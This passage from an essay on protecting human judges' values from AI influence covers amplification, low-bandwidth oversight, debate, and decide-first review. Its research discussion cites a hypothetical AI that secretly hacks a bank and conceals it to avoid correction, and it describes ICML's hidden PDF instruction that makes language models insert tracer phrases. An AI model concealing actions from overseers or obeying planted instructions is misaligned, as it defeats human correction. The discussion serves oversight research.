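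The post by crazy88 sets out his reasons. Some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. A fully informed judge would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She might then see each life quite differently from the person who lived it, or the process might drive her insane. Her verdict would also depend on when someone asked her, since people's outlooks change. A judge accustomed to perfection might also decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

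No hospital can make a doctor forget five years of using AI. Two separate panels, one of doctors who have worked with AI and one of doctors who have not, avoid this problem, but no judge on either panel can compare the two ways of working from experience. A milder form of Sobel's worry about a judge who has known perfection also applies here. Exposed judges who are used to getting an analysis in seconds may dismiss a slower way of deciding because it compares badly with their own, even if it served patients well.

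Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's points, that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A doctor who can't tell which of two patients is likelier to survive may think it right to treat them as equals and take whoever came first. If she then sees on a screen that their chances are 62% and 58%, treating them as equals looks like a decision to ignore a four-point difference. The figures are true and relevant, but they also remove the ignorance that had made equal treatment come naturally, so they could change what she values without anybody arguing with her.

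In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) described the ideal of full information as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives, and doubted both that people would care about the results and that anyone could have such a view. Norlin's (1995) review explains the first doubt with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. A fully informed version of her would need empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the actual person has none, the informed version's advice may not move her. Similarly, telling an unexposed judge "you would agree if you had used the tools" gives her little reason to agree. It is a prediction about what would happen to her, and a judge who had been manipulated could make the same prediction.

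Rosati's other doubt is whether one person can compare lives that call for different characters. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easy, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. But fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different kind of person from fully appreciating a life of obtuseness. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer one.

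Sobel (2009) also uses ice cream, but to make the opposite point. A careful tester cleanses the palate between flavours, makes sure the person is equally hungry each time, and varies the order. These precautions give people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing, without anyone needing to know the right flavour in advance. The two examples suggest that the length of exposure matters a lot. An afternoon with an AI tool is probably closer to tasting a flavour, while ten years of daily use is closer to acquiring a character.

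Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that imagining a fully informed judge raises difficult problems, not that such a judge is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory that required her to know only what she can might satisfy Rosati, who writes of ordinary conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The panel's defenders can accept this, because they need judges who know only as much as a good briefing can teach. But they must then accept some doubt about whether the two groups know the same things.

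A panel that speaks only for values still needs facts, because its judges must know what they are being asked about. The philosopher David Enoch has raised a general version of the objection that such facts are unnecessary, which Sobel (2009) tries to answer. Enoch compares informing a person to charging a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the panel's values are the baseline, there seems to be no independent right answer that information could bring them closer to. Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate understanding of the option, so that her preference is about the real thing. A judge who approves the bed rule because she thinks it exempts children has not approved the actual rule.

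### Letting one group vote and another predict

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes separating decisions about values from predictions about policy. Voters would say what they want, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would bet in markets on which policies would raise it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with a system for aggregating information. He wants to replace only the second, which he thinks works badly.

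In the hospital case, the unexposed panel would write the measure of success and never read the AI's report. It might add one point for each patient who leaves hospital alive and subtract half a point for each patient staff move out of a bed to make room. Specialists, or a market, would then predict which allocation rule would score highest. Hanson's proposal allows the measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so the panel would not have to count only survivors.

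The scheme's weakness is that the panel has to say in advance everything that matters. Suppose the highest-scoring rule turns out never to admit anyone over 85. Many panel members might object at once, although none thought to include age in the measure. Their objection would be the first evidence of a value they held all along. Hanson's voters could change the measure at a later vote, but by then the hospital would have turned patients away. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he doesn't think values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

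A reader of Hanson's blog raised a different problem, that people sometimes vote for things that are better than their values. The reader guessed that most members of the Congress that passed the Civil Rights Act held values under which racism made sense, and observed that many voted for the act anyway. This is speculation about what legislators privately thought. But if it is even partly right, an institution that collected only people's values and left the rest to prediction would lose the good judgment people sometimes show when facing an actual decision.

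### Concrete cases, new questions and old prejudices

Critics of a values-only panel can build on this to argue that values appear only in concrete cases. Someone may say in a questionnaire that age should never count, then hesitate when the last bed must go to either a 25-year-old or a 90-year-old. The institution learns more about what they value from that hesitation than from their general statement. If so, a panel that never judges cases can't supply a reliable baseline.

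The panel can judge concrete cases, though, as long as someone else settles the facts first. The institution can describe two patients, state each one's chance of survival, and ask who should get the bed, which a judge can answer without knowing anything about AI. Participants in the simulated influenza pandemic mentioned earlier dealt with a similar question. This approach works less well for values that concern doubt itself, such as how much evidence a hospital should have before it turns a patient away. The institution could, for example, state how often the model has been wrong about similar patients, but people may treat a stated error rate more casually than their own doubts about a real patient.

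New situations are harder for the panel, because its members may have no settled view to report. A hospital might ask whether it may refuse a patient a bed because of a prediction that no doctor can explain, or whether its rule for refusing beds may change every week as the developers retrain the model. Doctors who began their careers before AI never had to decide such things. If unexposed judges answer anyway, they will probably reason from the most similar case they know, such as a consultant who refuses to give reasons. Their answers will then be new opinions, which can't serve as a record of what people valued before AI.

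Exposed judges may have no settled view either, and any view they do have may have been shaped by the systems in question. The panel's defenders could therefore let members answer "no settled view" and record that as a finding. They could also ask members what would be a good way to form a view. A judge with no opinion about weekly changes to the rule may still be sure that hospitals should hear from patients first and that the system's developer should not write the only briefing. Such answers give the institution a standard for judging how people's opinions develop, though they don't settle whether the rule should change weekly. On older questions, such as whether age or order of arrival should matter, the panel can still supply an ordinary baseline.

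The most serious criticism is that isolation doesn't improve values. People who avoid AI still get their opinions from families, newspapers and professional training, and some of those opinions are prejudices. Isolation would preserve a panel's dislike of disabled patients along with its concern for them. If exposed judges lost that prejudice because they learned from an AI tool how well disabled patients recover, the institution would see a gap between the two groups and might mistake the improvement for drift.

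Defenders can reply that a baseline is only a point of comparison. Doctors in a medical trial use the control group to find out what the drug did, without assuming that the group is healthier than the patients who took it. Likewise, the institution would learn from the panel's answers that something had changed, and people would then have to find out whether the change was for the better. This reply succeeds, but defenders who make it give up any claim that the panel's values should prevail. An institution that let the panel veto the exposed judges' decisions would need another argument.

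Work on fully informed judges can help the institution decide how to examine the gap. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines that a person's fully informed self converts to a religion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so the informed self cannot justify the same step to the actual person. Shemmer argues that advice becomes an imposition if nobody could justify it, even in principle, to someone the uninformed person has good reason to trust.

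The panel could hold exposed judges to the same standard for the remaining 15 points. If they demand fewer lives because they have watched families accept such a rule, they can say so, and the panel can ask a doctor it trusts to check. If they can say only that age seems more important since they started using the assistant, the panel has no reason to follow them. Failing to explain the change would not prove drift, because people are often bad at putting experience into words. Shemmer allows for this by requiring only that a trusted third person could see the justification, even if the uninformed person could not.

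The institution could also give both groups a vote. The post by crazy88 defends a similar idea, a parliament of versions of one person who have developed along different paths. They vote on choices and make trades, so no single version has to live every life or forget any of them. But crazy88 concedes that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that a parliament chosen at random could be full of people driven mad by their experiences. A hospital's mixed panel would face milder forms of both problems. An unexposed member would not know what she had missed, and the outcome would depend on how many seats each group received, which is also a question about whose values should count.

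## Protecting judges by showing them less

An institution could also let its judges work on AI cases but limit how much of each case they see. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want, debated such a limit in 2018. They worried mainly that a single message could turn a helpful person against the task, not that judges' values might shift over years of using AI. As with isolation, a judge who sees less is safer but also knows less.

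### Splitting a question among helpers

The idea comes from iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks too complicated for anyone to do or judge. OpenAI's examples are designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands each to a helper and combines the answers. The helpers can split their own questions further. Developers then train a new AI system to do what the whole group did, and copies of that system become the helpers in the next round. In the hospital case, a judge who can't assess the whole survival model might ask one helper which patients the records cover and another whether the references exist.

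The method can work only if enough people, each doing a small part, can together reason about anything. *Towards formalizing universality* treats whether they can as an open question. The helpers must also be trying to help.

### Messages that turn a helper

Paul Christiano, whose approach this is, addresses the second condition in *Universality and security amplification*. He wants each member of the group to be corrigible, which here means being honest with the person they are talking to, volunteering useful information and following instructions. He calls a series of messages an attack if it makes someone stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince a helper to sabotage the group's work.

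A large group can cope with rare lapses by individual members. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and a group of mostly sound members could overrule him. But if ten copies of him read the same persuasive argument for sabotage, all ten would give in.

He therefore proposes splitting questions until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the questions that nobody can split further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can split any question that might contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on one person, and a group of such groups would be even harder to attack.

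To measure complexity, Christiano imagines someone thinking up questions at random, using many strategies. If µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rarer questions are more complex. For example, someone might ask when an event happened while working out whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Since many larger questions lead to this one, it should come up more often than any one of them, which makes it simpler.

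This works only if nobody could easily guess the larger question from the smaller one. When each question has 16 pieces, no single larger question may have a probability above 1/32 given one of its pieces, so each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original (2⁵ = 32). In this scheme, a piece is simpler because the helper can't see the whole. Christiano is sure his definition of complexity isn't the right one and expects a better one to replace it.

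He also suggests how to test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, he thinks they would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, so their questions would be equivalent to 20 million to 2 billion random ones. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ would, and he doesn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. These are his intuitions about a thoughtful, well-briefed person, and he doesn't report running the test.

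Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, estimates that a person who could receive any of 10⁸ different inputs would see about 10 words of ordinary English at a time, and one who could receive any of 10³⁰ would see about 38 words. The question "Did the records include patients who never got a bed?" is 10 words long.

Saunders calls someone under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the case as she can. She can use common sense, but if an attack corrupts one copy of her, it can easily spread to the others. The low-bandwidth overseer can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could record her answer to each one in a lookup table and replace her with it. Saunders concludes that if a lookup table with many helpers couldn't do a task, a low-bandwidth overseer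 couldn't do it either.

### The translator who needs the whole sentence

Christiano accepts that splitting tasks loses some abilities, and illustrates this with translation, an example he credits to Wei Dai. A translator may have learned French from thousands of sentences without being able to state the rules she follows. She can use this knowledge only by translating, so she can't use all of it if she never sees a whole sentence. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions.

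Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that the loss goes well beyond translation. Splitting a task well takes competence, an understanding of what the request means, and a sense of what would help the person who made it. Dai thinks people know much of this the way the translator knows French, and can use that knowledge fully only when they see the whole task.

A sentence can have two meanings, and someone with a shallow grasp of the language often won't notice the second. An overseer who sees only fragments would likewise take requests too literally without realising it. Dai also describes what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. He can't fully explain how he does this, so he can't write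 it down for helpers who each see ten words.

Christiano had suggested that the group could make up for lost abilities by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Dai objects that if the helpers contribute little beyond following literal instructions, it is unclear why developers should use amplification when they could train a system on those sources directly. He adds that the outside experts are also people, so the same problem applies to them. Showing them large pieces of a task risks corrupting them, and the system would then learn from corrupted experts. If they see only small pieces, the system won't get all the information it needs. Dai concludes that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least not in any way that is clear to him.

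Saunders sees similar drawbacks to the limit. He writes that with a low-bandwidth overseer, the AI no longer learns to reason as people do, but copies explicit rules for reasoning that people must first work out. He thinks other methods, such as searching through possible solutions, might recover the lost performance, but the added difficulties made him more nervous about the whole approach.

### Bad intentions and honest mistakes

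The dispute was partly about the word "corrigibility". Dai had taken it to include modelling the user and noticing ambiguity about as well as a typical person does. Christiano explained in the comments that he meant a system that helps as best it can, however good its best is. Dai added a note to the post saying that the two used the word differently. Christiano accepted that his earlier writing was unclear and said he still had no simple definition.

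Dai tested the distinction with an example in which someone asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would consider this wrong. Christiano considers this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI kept the hack secret because it knew the user would otherwise stop it, or if it weakened the user's usual ways of correcting it. He thinks developers can avoid failures of corrigibility more reliably, because they require the AI to do something, whereas a mistake may only require it not to know something.

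He then proposed a three-step plan. Developers would first make sure the AI reliably avoids incorrigible behaviour. They would then find out whether this creates what he calls a "basin of attraction" toward good outcomes, where a system that starts out roughly right tends to improve because people can keep correcting it. Finally, they would make the AI competent enough to start inside that basin. He expected a competent system to avoid the bank hack, and thought that even this mistake wouldn't be nearly bad enough to put a system outside the basin.

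Christiano thought Dai's argument applied mostly to the third step, and called it a reasonable but not decisive objection. He agreed that a small set of simple reasoning steps could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but hoped that a group built from such steps would become better at this as it grew. Dai replied that until then, the AI would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano did not expect the AI to be substantially more dangerous than a human assistant, because modelling the user well is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is.

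Another participant gave examples of knowledge that is hard to pass on in pieces. Someone can tell an awkward friend not to read replies from slips of paper on a date, but it's much harder to explain why in a way that prevents similar mistakes. The participant feared that a judgment passed through many well-meaning helpers would be distorted. Christiano accepted that people have a lot of unspoken knowledge but denied that an AI must share it to be safe.

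The distinction between competence and intent is useful for panels of human judges too. If a hospital panel approves a bad survival model because its members can't read statistics, they may reverse the decision when they see the results. If an AI has led them to care less about older patients, they may look at the same results and see nothing wrong. This is a good reason to protect judges' values first. But patients may also die before anyone corrects a mistake made through incompetence. The panel has to learn that it made the mistake, which is harder if it sees only small pieces of the results.

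Christiano wrote that even if his plan worked, people would still have to find out whether they could avoid value drift while thinking things through. Limiting what a judge sees may protect her from a hostile argument, but her values can still change as she reflects.

### Is there a workable middle?

One commenter described a trade-off in how much overseers see. If they see more, the system could be competent but may develop bad intentions, while if they see very little, it may keep good intentions but be too incompetent to help. The commenter asked whether some amount in between would give enough competence and good intentions, and nobody in the discussion could say.

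One suggestion for easing this trade-off was to train the overseer extensively beforehand. She may see only a few words while she works, but nothing limits how much she can learn before she starts. Developers could train her for months, write her a manual with checklists, and test her with questions designed to make her slip. Dai doubted that this would be enough. He couldn't think of training that would teach people to spot errors in small pieces without amounting to a fixed procedure, which a computer could follow instead. Christiano replied that even on small inputs, people can do much more than a program written by hand.

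A hospital could prepare its judges in the same way. Before they saw any of the AI's report, it could teach them to ask which patients the data leave out and how often the model is wrong about older people. The judges would probably catch the faults that the manual's writers had thought of. They would be less likely to catch a fault that was new or that appeared only when someone compared two parts of the report.

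Another commenter asked how large a piece of a task has to be before it becomes dangerous. Christiano answered that simplicity was just one of many reasons for thinking an input safe, and the one he had relied on. The other reasons matter because length is a crude measure of risk. A single sentence telling a judge that she alone can save a patient may be more dangerous to her values than a thousand-row table of blood pressures.

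### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, researchers tested whether people could solve problems in small steps. They ran a programming relay in which each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the relay worked best when an earlier player had understood enough of the problem to split it well.

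An organiser later said that the relay hadn't been very informative. The groups found the problems hard, and nobody could tell whether the problems, the mix of players or the software was the reason. The relay also limited time, not the amount of text, so a fast reader could see everything. It did not test safety, because nobody tried to corrupt the players. It is now mainly of historical interest.

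Someone in the discussion of Dai's post suggested a test in which an expert with bad intentions would recommend deceptive actions in a simulated environment, and a group of people who each saw only a fragment would have to catch every one. The reply was that nobody planned to run it.

The 2025 method of partitioned human supervision, described earlier, also relies on judges with limits, but those limits come from gaps in their own knowledge. The method therefore can't establish whether judges are safer when an institution deliberately shows them less.

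Saunders reports that Christiano also tried an informal game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with simpler claims about the lines around the left ear. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. If he is right, a judge who sees almost none of an image can sometimes settle a question about the whole of it, though she depends on an honest debater who has seen it all.

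### A one-page summary for the intensive-care panel

Saunders mentions a milder option, in which a highly competent person decides based on someone else's summary of the relevant factors. For the hospitals, this might mean replacing the AI's long report on the bed rule with a one-page summary. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the summary says | What the full report would also show |
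|---|---|
| The model predicts survival correctly for 90% of patients | It is right for only 65% of patients over 85 |
| It draws on 12,000 past admissions | The records leave out everyone who was refused a bed |
| The rule would save 35 lives each winter | The plausible range runs from 5 to 65 |
| The measure of success is leaving hospital alive | Patients transferred to another hospital count as having left alive |

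Every line of the summary is true. A specialist might ask about the first three, because age, missing patients and uncertainty are standard concerns. The last is harder to question, because "leaving hospital alive" seems to need no explanation. As Dai points out about ambiguous sentences, a judge can't ask which meaning the writer intended if she doesn't know there is more than one.

Splitting the full report among the judges could hide the same fault. Suppose one judge reads that patients transferred to another hospital are counted as leaving alive, a common practice in such records. Another reads that the smallest hospital sends its sickest patients to a larger one, which is good practice. Neither would see a problem, but someone who read both passages would realise that the model counts many of the sickest patients as survivors and so overestimates survival for similar patients.

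The summary also gives much less protection than Christiano had in mind. A 400-word page is about ten times the 38 words that correspond to the figure he considered unsafe. By his measure, a panel that reads one page is almost as open to attack as one that reads everything, and it loses much of the information.

Shorter pieces wouldn't necessarily help either, because his estimate concerns messages that make a person stop cooperating. The short suggestions in the autocomplete experiments shifted people's opinions without doing that. Many small pieces with the same slant could similarly shift a judge's opinions, even if no single piece counted as an attack.

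Much would also depend on who wrote the summary. If an AI wrote it, the judges would be reading AI output, and the experiments with search results suggest that they might adopt its stance. If a specialist who uses AI every day wrote it, her own values could affect what she left out. Omissions would matter less for questions of value, which judges can answer from short descriptions of patients, than for the survival model, where the panel might need the missing details.

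The hospitals could borrow from the image game by having two specialists read the whole report and argue before the panel. The judges would read only the passages on which the specialists disagreed. If one specialist claimed that the model counted transferred patients as survivors, the judges could check by reading two paragraphs. But if neither specialist noticed the fault, or both thought it too minor to mention, the judges would never see those paragraphs. This arrangement protects the judges but exposes the specialists to the whole report, so the hospitals would still need some way of checking the specialists' values.

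## Exposure limited by order, task or time

An institution can also let judges see whole cases and limit their exposure to AI by controlling when they see the AI's view, what they may ask AI to do, or how long they use it. Any such arrangement has to keep judges competent enough to find faults in advanced AI work and independent enough that their values and conclusions remain their own.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

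The simplest arrangement changes only when a judge sees the AI's conclusion. She studies the case and writes down her verdict before reading it. She may then revise her verdict, but the institution keeps both versions.

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) proposed in *Context Management Toolbox*. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the letter forms in the disputed document before seeing anything the suspect wrote. The FBI's laboratory moved toward a linear approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the change was at least partly a response to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. Examiners reason in a circle when they let the suspect's print influence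 what they see in the blurred print from the scene.

Experts are open to this kind of influence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which researchers led fingerprint examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that a systematic review found effects of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These results show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how much sequential unmasking reduces it.

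Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that LSU-E orders information so that experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist examines the body before reading anything about the death. In the hospital case, judges would see plain counts of admissions, refusals and deaths first, then the AI's predictions, then its recommendation.

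*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply to a common objection to withholding context, which is that context makes decisions more accurate. Thompson modelled forensic decisions mathematically and found that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners quicker to declare a match. This reply works less well for AI, because an AI's analysis of a survival model is usually relevant to whether the model is sound. Hiding the analysis permanently would make judgments less accurate, but delaying it until the judge has formed her own view would reduce accuracy much less.

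### Readers who look before the AI does

Radiologists already choose between these orders. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* distinguishes AI as a second reader, which the radiologist consults after reading the images herself, from AI as a concurrent reader, whose results she sees as she reads. When AI is the first reader, she reviews only what it has picked out.

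In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. Deciding first therefore didn't prevent people from abandoning correct answers, and students, the least experienced participants, did so most.

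On these figures, participants would gain overall if the AI were right in more than about 26% of cases, and students would gain if it were right in more than about 42%. The calculation assumes people would react the same way to a much worse AI, which is unlikely. It also treats every error as equally serious, although a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm.

Wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy much more in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two studies used different images,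 tasks and error rates, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of order. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites more direct evidence from earlier work, in which making people commit to a decision before they saw AI advice could reduce over-reliance.

Keeping the verdicts from before and after a judge sees the AI's output also shows how the AI changed the judge's mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for each change. Sometimes the AI had drawn attention to a finding they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who becomes surer without looking again has deferred to the AI rather than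 learned something from the image, as a resident who spots a missed finding does.

The main drawback of having judges decide before they see AI output is the extra time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that radiologists finish faster with AI as a concurrent reader than as a second reader, and perform only minimally worse. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut average reading time from 21 seconds to 13, though readers also caught fewer cancers. A judge who decides first gives up most of this saving, because she does the whole job before getting any help. Patients may value the extra effort. In one of the two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when doctors looked at its output only after making their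 own assessment.

Judges may also treat the first verdict as a formality. Lin and colleagues recommend that people state their own assumptions before an AI helps them, but they list "ritualization" as one way this can fail, with users giving generic, low-effort answers to get past the prompt. An institution could discourage this by comparing first verdicts with the facts once they are known and giving judges credit for good ones.

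A judge who decides a case before seeing the AI's view of it is protected only from that view. If she has spent three years drafting policy with an AI assistant, its influence will still affect her first verdict. The arrangement also fails if she can't form a first view unaided, as most people couldn't with a thousand-page physics proof.

### AI that explains but does not evaluate

Another way to limit exposure is to let AI help judges understand a case but not decide it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried this under one of its two policies for reviewing papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. Policy A banned language models from every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use a model to learn about background concepts, find related work and polish their finished reviews, but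 not to summarize the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors.

Under the suggested workflow for Policy B, the reviewer reads the paper herself and asks the model to clarify what she doesn't follow. She then stops using the model and writes her summary, her judgment and her three main reasons for it. The model may edit her prose only after she has done this.

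The organisers surveyed past reviewers before choosing this design. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred Policy A as reviewers and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. About 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. These shares are rough, because only 224 of the 1,600 people contacted in two surveys replied. Still, they suggest that a conference with a complete ban would lose some reviewers, including competent ones.

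Some reviewers also broke the ban, though ICML had assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that 506 of these reviewers used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share among Policy A reviews must have been higher, since only some reviewers worked under that policy. ICML rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

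The post first linked those papers to all 506 reviewers, but a correction on 26 March gave the number as 398. Each submission needed a nominated reviewer from among its authors, and a paper was penalized when its nominated reviewer broke the rule. The other 108 reviewers had no active submission that depended on them.

The organisers caught them by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF for language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. But a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the text, and the method would mostly catch people who pasted in a paper and copied out the result, so the figure of 506 is a minimum.

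ICML's posts about the rules and the violations don't compare the quality of reviews under the two policies. ICML said it might assign some reviewers at random to compare the policies' scores and outcomes, and might publish the results, but that comparison would cover only reviewers who would accept either policy. For now, the closest evidence is the earlier finding that AI-assisted reviews agreed with conferences' final decisions slightly less often than unassisted ones, though those reviewers had chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

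An explanation can also easily become an evaluation without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital judge asks an assistant how the survival model deals with patients who never got a bed, and it replies that the model "corrects for them using a standard method". "Corrects" implies that the correction works, and "standard" implies that she needn't worry about it. If the same system wrote the report, the assistant is also defending its own work.

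### Evidence without verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a stricter version of this idea. The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI checker searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Human raters from an online platform, working without it, judged 75.1% correctly.

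The checker also estimated its own confidence, which the researchers used to divide the work. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3%. The AI was better overall, but people could still improve on its judgments in the hard cases.

Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the checker's work on those cases. Raters with no help averaged 69.3% accuracy. Those who saw only the search results and the chosen quotations averaged 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. When the checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

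Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the checker was right, at 84% to 86%, but worse than raters with no help when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The best overall result, 91.3%, came from accepting the checker's verdict where it was confident and using a majority vote of raters with the evidence everywhere else.

This is the clearest experimental support for any of these arrangements, but the benefit did not last. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call the right combination of people and AI a "moving target". A panel of intensive-care specialists would probably be more like the practised raters than the beginners,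 so it might gain little from the same help.

Accurate evidence can also be slanted, because the checker chose which quotations to show and, if it was biased towards one conclusion, could choose only those that supported it. The raters could see its searches and look further, which limits this danger if they have time. The method helps less with questions of value, because no search can find the right answer. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, and that researchers may have no good way to establish correct answers to moral questions.

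### Experts who brief an unexposed panel

An institution could instead keep its panel away from AI and have specialists who use AI explain the case. The panel would draw on the specialists' competence, but how independent of AI tools it remained would depend on what the specialists passed on to it.

A specialist who has worked with the AI's report for a month will pass on facts about the survival model, along with a choice of which facts matter and words for describing them. If the report measures success as "patients who leave hospital alive", she may repeat the phrase without thinking about it. The panel cannot tell which of her sentences came from the AI, and after a while she can't either. One briefer could give twelve judges the same slant, much as a shared chatbot could.

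Forensic laboratories have a similar difficulty. Some give fingerprint examiners only the prints from an investigation, but somebody still has to decide what is relevant, and that person has usually seen the rest of the file. A briefer has the same role, so the institution needs rules for briefers as well as for judges.

The rules Bodkin and colleagues propose for auditors of AI research could serve as a model. Auditors may use AI to find and learn things while they prepare, but they must then conduct the audit and justify their opinions from their own understanding. Nobody may audit work they contributed to or supervised, new auditors take over periodically, and a review board looks for signs that auditors rely too much on AI. In a hospital, these rules would bar the AI system's developers from briefing the panel and bar briefers from reading out AI-written text. Nobody has tested the rules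 on auditors, and they would not stop a briefer from passing on a slant that she sincerely shares.

Setting the order of the briefer's own work might help more. If she studies the hospital's records and writes down her concerns before she opens the AI's report, the panel can compare her notes from before and after and see what the report changed. She should also give the panel evidence but not her recommendation, given what happened to the raters who saw verdicts.

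Hearing from two briefers who disagree may not make a panel more accurate. In the experiment with fact-checkers, one group of raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on either, but they were no more accurate than raters with no help. The researchers suggest that raters may have skipped the material because there was so much of it. Human briefers who can answer questions may hold a panel's attention better than two long written arguments.

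An institution could test whether its briefings convey more than facts. One specialist writes a briefing before seeing the AI's report, and another writes one after seeing it. The institution shows each version to a separate group of 200 members of the public and asks only which of two patients should get a bed, a question that doesn't depend on how the model works. If the groups' answers differ, the AI's report has probably influenced more than the public's understanding of the model, though the specialists' own opinions may also differ. With groups of that size, a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

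Even with perfect briefings, the panel's competence would remain borrowed, because its members would be unlikely to find a fault that the briefers missed.

### Periods with and without AI

Airline pilots practise flying by hand so that they can take over when the autopilot fails, and judges could similarly alternate periods with and without AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes drills and rotations based on this idea. Lin and colleagues also describe oversight as a perishable skill that institutions should test regularly with AI switched off. Neither paper specifies how often to do this, and there is little evidence on how much practice is enough.

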